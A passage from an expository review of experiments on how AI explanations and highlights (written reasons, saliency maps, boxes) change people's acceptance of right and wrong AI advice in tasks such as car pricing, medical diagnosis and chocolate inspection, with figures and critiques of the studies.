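Comparing the plainest interface with the richest does not isolate the effect of explanations, because the richest one also added the separate verdicts. Those verdicts account for most of the fall in caught mistakes. Averaged over the versions with and without explanations, they lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04), while the fall due to explanations was small and could easily be chance. Each person also saw only four wrong verdicts, and the four interfaces did not differ significantly in how often people rejected them (p = 0.218). The study is therefore better evidence that explanations fail to help people catch mistakes than that they make people miss more.

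Showing the separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed. On those cars, it raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, both rates changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation anyway, even though both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both.

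### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether more agreement helps depends on how often the AI is right. The share of correct decisions is:

**(share of cases the AI gets right × acceptance of right advice) + (share it gets wrong × rejection of wrong advice)**

With the rates from the used-car study, the plainest and richest interfaces give these results:

| AI accuracy | Correct decisions, plainest interface | Correct decisions, richest interface |
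|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.4% | 73.2% |
| 75% | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 60% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| 40% | 53.4% | 52.2% |

The richest interface leads to 9.6 more correct decisions per 100 correct AI diagnoses and 8.4 fewer per 100 wrong ones. These effects cancel out when the AI is right in about 47% of cases (8.4 ÷ (9.6 + 8.4)), so the interface does net harm only if the AI is less accurate than that.

This calculation assumes that the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice don't depend on the AI's accuracy, which is doubtful when the AI is right only 40% of the time. People who learn the outcomes of their decisions would probably notice the errors and stop listening, as the readers of book reviews seem to have done. A weaker AI's mistakes might also be easier to spot. The used-car participants never learned whether they had been right, so the assumption fits best where feedback is slow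 or absent, as it often is in diagnosis.

The break-even point also applies only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises to about 72%, and an AI that is right 75% of the time is only slightly above it.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a more general limit, which is that people's accuracy approaches the AI's own as they come closer to accepting all its advice. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people accept two-thirds of its advice, they can score anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which third they reject. An explanation that only raises acceptance narrows this range, removing the highest possible scores along with the lowest.

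### How much explanations inflate belief

*AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues on Chapman University's website, directly measured how strongly people believed AI advice, which acceptance rates don't show. In the study, 257 medical students in China each worked through 15 cases. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice either named one diagnosis or gave probabilities for several, with or without clinical reasons. Students earned more money when they put more points on the right diagnosis.

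GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases. When it was right, explanations raised the average probability students assigned to the right diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, explanations lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. Explanations did the most harm to students who had favoured the right diagnosis before they saw wrong advice. The probability these students assigned to it fell from about 80% to 35.7% if the advice had no explanation, and to 21.3% if it had one.

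Khanna and colleagues then calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each change of belief. If *p* is the student's belief in the recommended diagnosis before the advice and *d* the belief afterwards, the implied accuracy is:

**d(1 − p) ÷ [d(1 − p) + 4p(1 − d)]**

The 4 appears because a wrong recommendation could have named any of the four other diagnoses. Suppose a student gives all five diagnoses 20% and the AI recommends appendicitis. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the student should now give appendicitis 73%. A student who raises it to 88% is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time.

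| | Implied accuracy without explanation | Implied accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Advice wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The paper's headline figure is that students treated explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, the difference between 88.2% and a true rate rounded to 73%. Most of that gap isn't due to explanations, because students already overrated unexplained advice by 10.9 points. Explanations added 4.3 points when the advice was right and 3.4 when it was wrong. The headline figure also leaves out cases in which the AI was wrong, and over all cases students overrated the AI by about 13 points with explanations and 9 without.

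The two increases are similar in size, as one would expect if explanations persuade regardless of correctness. But the paper is a draft, and its figures don't always match. For example, the benefit of explaining right advice is 4.3 points in the abstract, 6.0 in the text and 6.3 in a table. According to the text, explanations made students worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong, but according to a note under the relevant table, students improved on the same index.

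Khanna and colleagues propose that an AI explain its advice only when its confidence is above 85%. They estimate that this would cover 45% of cases and that the AI would be right in 91% of them. In their simulation, the policy improves accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for explaining every case. That 0.6-point difference is smaller than the margins of error, and they did not test the policy on people.

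The estimate also seems to hold only if explanations work much better in high-confidence cases than in others. If their effects were the same everywhere (a gain of 6.0 points when the AI is right and a loss of 4.4 when it is wrong), the policy would improve accuracy by only about 2.3 points, which is less than explaining every case. This is because the AI would still be right in about 58% of the unexplained cases, and explanations with these effects help whenever it is right in more than about 42%. A threshold makes sense for this AI only if the AI is usually wrong in the cases below it, or if accepting a wrong diagnosis does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

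### When more agreement is the right policy

Defenders of explanations can accept all these results and still argue that people often agree with AI too little. In the used-car study, someone who accepted every AI verdict would have been right 75% of the time, compared with the 66.9% that people reached with the richest interface. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Anything that made them agree more often was therefore likely to improve their accuracy.

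Raees and Papangelis object that people who perform better by following an accurate system are only complying with it, which isn't appropriate reliance. This matters in practice when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. In 1,000 used-car decisions, people would get about 669 right with the richest interface and 618 with the plainest, but they would catch only about 89 of the AI's 250 mistakes with the richest, compared with 110 with the plainest. A company pricing cars would probably prefer the richest interface, but a hospital that keeps a doctor as a safeguard might not. Bansal and colleagues warn that explanations could reassure such experts so much that they agree with the AI blindly.

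### Explanations that do more than persuade

Averages over all explanations can also hide the kinds that do help people tell right advice from wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that some explanations increased both acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice on LSAT questions, which a general shift towards agreement cannot do. When students saw ChatGPT-5's explanations instead of only its answers, their agreement with right answers rose from 62.5% to 89.2%. They also replaced its wrong answers with right ones 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. Their accuracy was 72.5%, although the AI was right on only 60% of the questions. The expert explanations used by Bansal and colleagues produced much smaller gains.

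This is the strongest evidence against the view that explanations only persuade, but it comes from only 20 students per group and four wrong answers each. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from wrong answers, so one set may be a copying error. The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, which are closer to diagnosing from images.

An explanation can also include arguments against the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and 25 people saw each kind of explanation. In the table below, the rates for wrong answers are calculated from the other two columns.

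| What accompanied the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and the model's reasoning persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgement. Their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2, and it led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did. The two-sided arguments stand out for lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points, but with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, that fall could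 easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues had already tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers, which made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure but did not make them more accurate overall.

Even one-sided explanations sometimes reveal a mistake. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, 83.3% of those with consistent ones, and about 73% of those with none, counting answers both with and without links to sources. Only the consistent explanations raised agreement with wrong answers. However, the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions,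 so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

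## The case that highlights decide where people look

A highlight can change a decision without changing how much anyone trusts the AI. If a box appears around one bar in a mould of 81 chocolate bars, an inspector will probably look at that bar first, which makes a fault there easy to find. If that bar is intact, the inspector still has to search the other 80, and people tend to search them less thoroughly than they would have without the box. On this view, a highlight helps when it marks a fault and harms when it draws attention away from one.

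This account and the persuasion account predict different responses to misplaced highlights, such as a box around an intact bar in an image of chocolate. If explanations persuade people regardless of correctness, the box should still raise agreement with the AI's verdict. If highlights mainly steer attention, people might check the box, find nothing, overlook the real fault and reject a correct verdict. In experiments with such images, people often missed the fault and rejected the correct verdict.

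### Marks on X-rays and mammograms

Researchers were testing such marks long before anyone thought of them as explanations. Hospitals have used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays or mammograms for a radiologist to check. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, summarise about 30 years of research on visual cueing, the use of marks to show where a target may be. The marks usually improved people's performance a lot when they were accurate and made it much worse when they were not.

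In 1993, Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel compared several ways of marking possible tumours in radiological images. People were better at finding tumours inside the mark when it was a full circle than when it was a dashed circle or two vertical bars, but they were worse at finding tumours outside it.

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues found that when marks on a mammogram were on healthy tissue and there was a cancer elsewhere in the images, readers tended to conclude that the patient had no cancer. Other researchers found similar failures in luggage screening, endoscopic surgery and searches of military terrain. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling.

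Marks' errors are more harmful under many of the same conditions that make marks useful. People rely more on marks that are usually right, so they are less prepared for the occasional wrong one. Marks also help more when the task is hard, but people then miss more of the unmarked targets. Skill doesn't always protect them. In a 2008 mammography study, also by Alberdi and colleagues, marks improved the performance of weaker readers but worsened that of stronger ones. But in the mammography and aneurysm studies described earlier, wrong advice did the least harm to the most experienced readers.

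These studies recorded people's answers but not how they searched the image. A radiologist who misses a tumour outside the mark may never have looked at it, may have looked without recognising it, or may have decided it was harmless. Müller and colleagues used eye tracking to tell these possibilities apart.

### Inspecting 81 chocolate bars

Müller and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 30 people, mainly students. On every trial, participants first saw a message with the AI assessment, either "faulty" or "okay", and then a photograph of a mould with 81 bars in three rows. At most one bar had a small fault, such as an air bubble, a hair or a scratch. Participants had five seconds to decide for themselves. The researchers created the assessments without a real AI so that they could control exactly how often each kind of mistake occurred.

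Each person completed one block of trials with boxes and one without. In the block with boxes, a red outline appeared on the mould whenever the assessment was "faulty". Every trial with a box had a twin without one, which other participants saw. The blocks contained this mix:

| Kind of trial | Fault | AI assessment | Box | Trials, experiment 1 | Trials, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Yes | Faulty | On the fault | 42 | 70 |
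| Misplaced highlight | Yes | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9 | 15 |
| Miss | Yes | Okay | None | 9 | 15 |
| Correct rejection | No | Okay | None | 21 | 35 |
| False alarm | No | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9 | 15 |

In the block without boxes, the misplaced-highlight trials were ordinary correct detections, since there was no box to misplace. They show how well people found the same faults when the AI's output indicated only that a fault existed.

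Half of the boxes around intact bars appeared on moulds with a fault elsewhere, and half on moulds with no fault, so these boxes didn't indicate whether a mould was faulty. Participants didn't know the proportions, but the only good way to tell whether a mould had a fault was to search the remaining bars.

In experiment 1, boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% of trials and average decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. The AI assessment alone seems to have helped little, since people's error rates with it did not differ significantly from those in separate blocks without any AI.

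The faults in experiment 1 varied greatly in difficulty. People made errors on about 4% of the moulds with air bubbles but 45% of those with fractures. For experiment 2, the researchers used only fractures and copied one bar into every position of the mould to make the lighting uniform. This made the task harder, and the boxes helped more, reducing errors from 24.3% to 12.5% and decision times from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

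The averages conceal opposite effects in different kinds of trial:

| Kind of trial | Errors without boxes, exp. 1 | Errors with boxes, exp. 1 | Errors without boxes, exp. 2 | Errors with boxes, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Miss | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correct rejection | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
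| False alarm | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the effects on correct detections and misplaced highlights were statistically significant. In experiment 2, a box in the right place almost eliminated errors, while a misplaced one led people to pass more than half of the faulty moulds as intact.

### Where people looked

The eye tracker showed what people did on the trials with misplaced highlights.

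| Misplaced-highlight trials | Without boxes, exp. 1 | With boxes, exp. 1 | Without boxes, exp. 2 | With boxes, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the rest of the mould | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Trials in which people looked at the fault | 85.8% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 53.6% |

People shown boxes spent about 40% less time looking at the rest of the mould. The share of trials in which they looked at the fault fell by 10.3 percentage points in experiment 1 and 21.3 in experiment 2, while the error rate rose by 10.2 and 24.8 points. Because these changes are so close in size, most of the extra errors probably came from never looking at the fault. But this comparison uses group averages, and people sometimes see a fault out of the corner of their eye or look straight at one without noticing it.

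Total decision times on these trials barely changed, because people spent less time searching but more time inspecting the box. Measuring only decision times would therefore have missed the shorter search.

On false alarms, people also checked the box and shortened their search, from 2.7 to 1.5 seconds in experiment 1 and from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds in experiment 2. They decided faster, and because there was no fault to find, they made about as many errors as before.

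The boxes also affected trials in which none appeared. When a mould was intact and the AI assessment was "okay", people agreed slightly faster in the block with boxes, perhaps because the lack of a box reassured them. That reassurance would be dangerous when the AI has missed a fault. Errors on those trials rose by 7.8 points in experiment 2, but with 30 people that could be chance.

After a misplaced highlight, a few participants hardly searched the rest of the mould, a few searched at length, and the others fell at all points in between. Most looked at some other bars before deciding that a mould was intact. In experiment 2, individual error rates on these trials covered almost the whole possible range, so the average of 54.1% is a poor guide to how any one inspector performed. People who often passed the faulty moulds tended to decide quickly.

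### Why people rejected a right verdict

These errors were under-reliance, because the AI was right to assess the chocolate as "faulty" on all misplaced-highlight trials. Müller and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance in either experiment. In *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?*, a conference abstract on the same task, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld write that people don't trust explanations uncritically but sometimes check only the specific suggestion. In a factory, this would let a faulty mould go on to packaging even though the AI had correctly flagged it.

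The participants seem to have treated the box as all the evidence for the AI's verdict. If the marked bar was intact, they concluded that the verdict had no basis. Müller and colleagues point out that this inference would be odd elsewhere. If a heatmap highlighted the grass in a photograph of a dog, people would assume that something was wrong with the AI or the heatmap, not that the photograph didn't show a dog.

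One possible reason for the difference is that participants didn't know a right verdict could come with a wrong highlight. This can happen in real systems, because software often computes the highlight separately from the verdict, and different methods can mark very different areas for the same model. The other possible reason is that participants were saving effort. People can recognize a dog at a glance, but searching 80 bars in a few seconds is hard, so they may check only the highlighted ones. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. Training would help if people misunderstand highlights, but might do little if they are saving effort.

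Misplaced highlights increased errors more than any other AI mistake in the experiments, but the resulting error rate was similar to that for misses. With boxes in use, error rates in experiment 2 were 54.1% after misplaced highlights and 50.9% after misses. The increase was larger for misplaced highlights because they cancelled the benefit of a correct warning. Without boxes, the message "faulty" kept people searching, and they overlooked only 29.3% of the faults, compared with 43.1% after the message "okay".

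Highlighting the wrong place may have had a similar effect in the satellite experiment, where people stopped looking at the damaged building as soon as highlights of possible causes appeared.

### A better average with worse mistakes

The boxes improved average accuracy because the AI put them in the right place far more often than in the wrong one. In the 150 trials of experiment 2, the boxes prevented about 22 errors per person on correct detections but added about four on misplaced highlights and one on misses, so total errors fell from about 36 to 19 per person.

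The 45 trials where the AI was wrong about the mould or the location accounted for about a third of all errors without boxes and almost nine-tenths of those that remained with them. With boxes, people became very good at the cases the AI could already handle but were less likely to catch its mistakes.

In experiment 2, every 100 well-placed boxes prevented 30.8 errors and every 100 misplaced ones caused 24.8. At those rates, the break-even point for moulds with a fault that the AI has detected is about 45% (24.8 ÷ (24.8 + 30.8)). Boxes would reduce errors overall if a larger share than that were in the right place, and 82% were in the experiment. Like the break-even point for the used-car interface, this one assumes that people would respond in the same way to a less accurate AI.

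The calculation also treats every fault as equally serious. If the AI often misplaced its box on moulds with a splinter of glass, inspectors could catch more faults in total but miss more glass. A company would have to test inspectors separately on cases with misplaced highlights to find such a problem.

Some features of the experiments may have made the boxes look better or worse than they would in practice. Two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than most inspectors see unless the AI sends them only doubtful cases. The five-second limit may have encouraged people to stop searching early. Experts might search differently from students.

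False alarms probably did so little harm because of the material. Every irregularity in the chocolate was a fault, so one look at the marked bar was enough to rule out a false alarm. In a medical image, a highlight may surround a harmless shadow that looks a little like disease, and the highlight can affect how the reader interprets the shadow as well as where they look. Inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study often accepted false alarms of this sort.

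Müller and colleagues mention another of their group's experiments, in which moulds could contain several faults and the AI highlighted only some of them. A small number of participants stopped searching once they saw a highlighted fault. Radiologists call this problem "satisfaction of search", where finding one abnormality makes them more likely to overlook a second.

### When saliency maps helped

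Saliency maps from real models are seldom as tidy as the boxes in the chocolate experiments. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of how such maps affect people's work with images. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, in at least one comparison 26 found that maps improved performance, 14 found that they made it worse and 33 found no effect. Many studies appear in more than one group, for instance because maps helped with some images and not with others. These counts don't reflect the size of the effects, and only about half of all the studies reported statistical tests.

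Whether maps helped depended mostly on the task. They often helped people examine the AI, especially when it was wrong. People could see from a map, for example, that a model had based its answer on an irrelevant feature of the image. Maps were much less useful for judging the image itself, as in diagnosis. They usually made no difference there, and when they did help, the AI's prediction was right. When the AI was wrong, maps sometimes led people to repeat its mistake. Results with medical experts were also mostly disappointing.

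Müller explains this by distinguishing where something is from what it is. A saliency map can show which part of a face influenced an age estimate, but people already know to look at the wrinkles around the eyes. They have difficulty estimating an age from those wrinkles. In one of the studies, maps did not make people better at guessing ages, and distorted maps were no worse than normal ones.

Location matters more in chess, where much of the skill is noticing the important pieces. In another study, one kind of map helped experienced players choose moves, while two others hurt their play by highlighting too few or too many positions. Players also tended to miss important features that the maps left out, as the attention account predicts.

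People can also learn where to look from maps. In two studies, people who received maps as feedback while learning to tell very similar categories apart did better in a later test.

One finding in the review seems to count against the attention account. The quality of a map usually had little effect on performance, but if maps steer attention, bad ones should do harm. Müller answers that the location of a map can't matter much when finding the right place isn't the difficult part. That is plausible, but the review could not test it properly because it excluded studies with simulated AI, such as the chocolate experiments, and studies of target detection that could not separate the effect of the maps from that of the AI's answers. Müller therefore cites the chocolate experiments as suggestive evidence, and calls misplaced highlights more harmful there than any other AI error. The error rates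 after misses show that this is true of the increase in errors but hardly of the final error rate.

The review also does not rule out persuasion. Several studies found that maps increased agreement with the AI without making people more accurate. In one, clear and well-placed maps led people to accept the AI's predictions whether or not they were right. Evidently, a highlight can draw attention to the relevant part of an image and still make a wrong prediction look well founded.

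### Judgements of degree and missing highlights

After finding a fault, inspectors often have to decide how bad it is. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll tested whether heatmaps influence that decision. Participants looked at faulty chocolate bars, rated how severe each fault was and decided whether to discard the bar. On half the trials, a heatmap covered the areas that had led an algorithm to judge the bar faulty.

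The heatmaps had no overall effect, but they led people to discard more chocolate when the fault was large and inconspicuous, and less when it was smaller and easier to see. This may be because a heatmap can make a faint fault seem more prominent or partly hide a conspicuous one, but the experiment did not establish the reason. The shifts occurred only when people relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original image. People chose whether to inspect it, so those who did may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked. Müller and Knoll seem to have published the result only as a short conference abstract, which gives no effect sizes.

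On railways, a detector that fails to highlight a person on the track can have much worse consequences. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked people to rate a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near the tracks. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants viewed 48 sequences of ten images. They first saw each sequence without highlights, then compared each image side by side with its highlighted version. The AI missed at least one person in two-thirds of the sequences.

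Participants seem to have noticed most of these mistakes. In their written comments, they mentioned a miss in 62.7% of all sequences, close to the two-thirds that contained one. They had several advantages over the chocolate inspectors, including no five-second limit, the original image next to the highlighted one, and the explicit task of judging the AI. The experiment didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which mattered.

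Their ratings also depended on how easy the missed people were to see and where they were. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 95.0 when it highlighted everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight. Among the people who were hard to see, the average was 36.3 when the AI missed someone on the track just ahead of the train and 81.9 when it missed someone far away and clear of the track, even though participants had been told that the AI could only detect people and could not assess danger. The study shows how people judge missing highlights but not whether they would rely on the highlights, because participants only rated the AI and did not have to stop a train.

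### Highlights that mark errors in text

Highlights can also direct readers to doubtful sentences. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer questions about fictional company documents using AI-written summaries. Many of the summaries contained planted errors, which either contradicted the documents or made claims the documents didn't support. The researchers also used the AI as an error detector to determine which sentences to highlight. Participants could open the documents and had five minutes for each set of three multiple-choice questions.

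| What the reader saw | Correct answers, all questions | Correct answers, questions about sound content |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% | 89.9% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| Different colours for contradictions and unsupported claims | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Two colours and written explanations | 86.9% | 93.3% |

All three kinds of highlighting significantly improved accuracy overall. The last column shows no sign of the harm found with the chocolate bars. People did at least as well with highlighting as without it on questions about content without errors, most of which had no highlight. This is a reason to doubt that highlights always make people neglect what lies outside them. But readers knew from each question what to look for and had time to look in the five minutes allowed, unlike an inspector checking a full mould of chocolate bars.

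Kamei and colleagues then ran a small side experiment to see what happens when highlights are wrong. The same 12 people worked through 20 new summaries with two-colour highlights, but the researchers had flipped the labels on ten of the summaries. Participants answered 78.6% of the questions correctly with flipped labels and 90.0% with the detector's own labels (p = 0.04). Flipped labels did not clearly lead them to open the documents more often, so there is little evidence that they noticed the problem and checked more carefully.

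Flipping the labels may not have caused the difference, because the ten summaries with flipped labels were not the same as the ten without, and their questions may have been harder. Everyone also did this part last, so practice and tiredness could affect any comparison with the main experiment. Accuracy over all 20 summaries was 84.3%, not significantly below the 87.5% for two-colour highlights in the main experiment (p = 0.23).

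Even if flipping the labels did reduce accuracy, it may only have removed the benefit of the highlights, since people scored 78.6% with flipped labels and 78.1% without highlights. In the chocolate experiments, by contrast, people did clearly worse with misplaced boxes than with no boxes. To find out whether wrong highlights in text also reduce accuracy below the level without highlights, researchers would have to test the same summaries with correct labels, flipped labels and no highlights, varying the order between participants.

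## Whether written or visual explanations mislead more

Written reasons and highlights have both misled people, but mostly in separate experiments with different tasks and AI mistakes. To compare them fairly, researchers have to show the same wrong diagnosis with a written reason, a highlight, both, or neither, and count how often people accept it in each case. They also have to report results for right and wrong diagnoses separately, because average accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer mistakes.

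Two experiments used a similar design, one with chest X-rays and one with the praise that tutors give to students. In both, people accepted wrong advice 5 or 6 percentage points more often when it came with a written reason than when it came with a highlight. Adding a highlight to the written reason made people accept less wrong advice only in the X-ray experiment.

### Text, saliency maps or both on chest X-rays

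In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 healthcare practitioners to check an AI's suggestions on chest X-rays. The participants were doctors and medical students with training in reading such images, but not specialist radiologists. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as definitely present, maybe present or not present.

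Each person judged 20 images in each of four formats: the AI's suggestion alone, with a saliency map, with a short text, or with both. The researchers told participants that each format came from a different AI, but the same model made all the suggestions. It was right on 70% of the images, so each person saw about six wrong suggestions per format. Its texts, which it had learned to write from real radiology reports, could mention where a finding was, how large it was and how certain the diagnosis was.

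Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. On wrong suggestions, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined (p < 0.05 for each). Participants judged about 510 wrong suggestions in each format, so 7.3 points is about 37 extra mistakes. Text alone also raised agreement with suggestions overall, to 67.3%, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other formats.

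Kayser and colleagues conclude that text explanations cause over-reliance and that adding a saliency map reduces it. Their comparison of text with maps supports this better than their comparison of text with no explanation. When describing the results for wrong suggestions, they compare text with no explanation only for images where the facts in the text were relatively accurate. On those images, text made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI (p < 0.05). Some of the study's effects lost significance when the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

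### Accurate explanations of wrong diagnoses

Three radiologists rated the factual accuracy of every explanation on a seven-point scale, separately from the diagnosis, because an explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations at the median rating and compared the formats.

| AI's suggestion | Facts in the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
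| Wrong | Relatively accurate | People agreed 10.1 points more often with text than with no explanation |
| Right | Relatively inaccurate | People were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a map, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both |
| Wrong, or right | Relatively inaccurate if wrong, relatively accurate if right | People were right 83.6% of the time with both, 79.1% with a map, 77.3% with no explanation and 76.5% with text |

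The last row pools the images where the explanation and diagnosis matched in quality. All its percentages except the one for text are calculated from differences reported in the paper. Text and map together did best on these images, and their 6.3-point advantage over the suggestion alone (p < 0.005) was one of the study's clearest results.

The first two rows show a drawback of judging a diagnosis by its explanation. When a correct suggestion came with inaccurate facts, people who had a saliency map were more likely to reject it. Text made people more likely to agree regardless of how accurate its facts were, so they kept more of these correct diagnoses but also accepted more wrong ones. Adding a map therefore helps most when wrong diagnoses come with poor explanations and correct ones come with good explanations. In this study, wrong suggestions usually did come with lower-rated explanations.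 If a newer model described the image accurately even when its diagnosis was wrong, the map's advantage could shrink or disappear.

The 10.1-point effect is also based on few images. Only 24 of the 80 had a wrong suggestion, and most of those had lower-rated explanations, so probably no more than a dozen had an explanation that counted as relatively accurate.

### Why a map might weaken the effect of text

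A reader can compare a saliency map with the written explanation. If the text describes a shadow in the lower left lung but the map highlights the collarbone, the reader has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the two kinds of evidence in this way. The participants' ratings offer some support for this, because when they correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less accurate saliency maps as more useful, possibly because a poor map had helped them see the mistake.

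But if people were comparing the map with the text, that pattern should also have appeared in the ratings of the combined format, and it did not. People also did not seem to spend time comparing the two. They averaged 36.0 seconds per image with no explanation, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and only slightly more, 43.1, with both. They spent no longer on images with inaccurate explanations.

Another possibility is that the maps made the AI look less competent. Participants estimated that the AI with saliency maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. People with a lower opinion of the AI will reject more of its mistakes without examining either explanation closely. This would also explain why people given both kinds of explanation rejected more correct suggestions when the facts were poor. It would not easily explain why the combination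 did so well when correct diagnoses came with good explanations and wrong ones with bad explanations, so people probably used some of the explanations' content.

### Written reasons and highlighted words in tutoring

The tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues produced a similar result for text alone but not for text combined with highlights. Its 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise. They had studied guidelines that define effective praise as specific and focused on the student's effort instead of ability. GPT-4 supplied the verdicts, written reasons and highlights.

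Each participant judged 20 messages in each of five conditions. In the conditions with AI, four of the AI's 20 verdicts were wrong. The table combines the paper's separate averages for tutors and other participants.

| What the person saw | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52.6% | 23.7% |
| Verdict alone | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.4% | 15.0% |
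| Verdict and written reason | 77.4% | 13.5% |
| Verdict, highlighted words and written reason | 77.9% | 12.1% |

Written explanations raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by about 6 points, averaged over the conditions with and without highlights (p = 0.004). They also reduced errors when the verdict was right by about 3 points (p = 0.004). Highlights had no significant effect on either measure (p = 0.48 and p = 0.13). Neither kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate overall.

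The AI's wrong diagnosis itself raised errors by 18 points compared with no AI, about three times as much as the written explanation added. Participants gave only one answer per message, so the acceptance rates also include mistakes they would have made without AI.

Unlike with the X-rays, highlights did not offset the text here. One reason may be that GPT-4 produced both explanations from the same instructions, so the highlights were unlikely to contradict the text. Participants could also read a short message in a few seconds without help finding the relevant part.

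The kind of mistake matters too. GPT-4 highlighted the words it classified as good praise, but in three of its four mistakes it rejected a good message, where it may have had little to highlight. If so, the experiment mainly shows that sparse highlights do not mislead people much, and does not show what effect a prominent highlight on the wrong words would have.

### Boxes compared with similar past cases

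The two larger medical experiments on visual explanations show how doctors respond when a highlight accompanies a wrong diagnosis, but neither included a written explanation. The Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes the first, by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. The physicians looked at each X-ray without AI advice, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, then settled on a diagnosis. The suggestion came with either a box around the suspicious area or a set of similar images from past cases.

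| Explanation | Correct diagnoses, AI right | Correct diagnoses, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar past cases | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes made physicians more accurate when the AI was right, but the researchers found no evidence that the type of explanation mattered when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in three quarters of the cases, and at that rate physicians diagnose correctly 75.5% of the time when shown boxes and 70.5% when shown similar cases.

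When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the physicians were also wrong about three quarters of the time, whichever explanation they saw. The experiment had no group that saw the suggestion without an explanation, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed to these errors. Each physician also saw only about two wrong suggestions.

Physicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis faster when it showed boxes than when it showed similar cases, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The researchers treat this speed as a rough measure of reliance without checking. Boxes may therefore give physicians less time to notice a mistake, even if they accept about the same number of mistakes.

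### Heatmaps of a biased model

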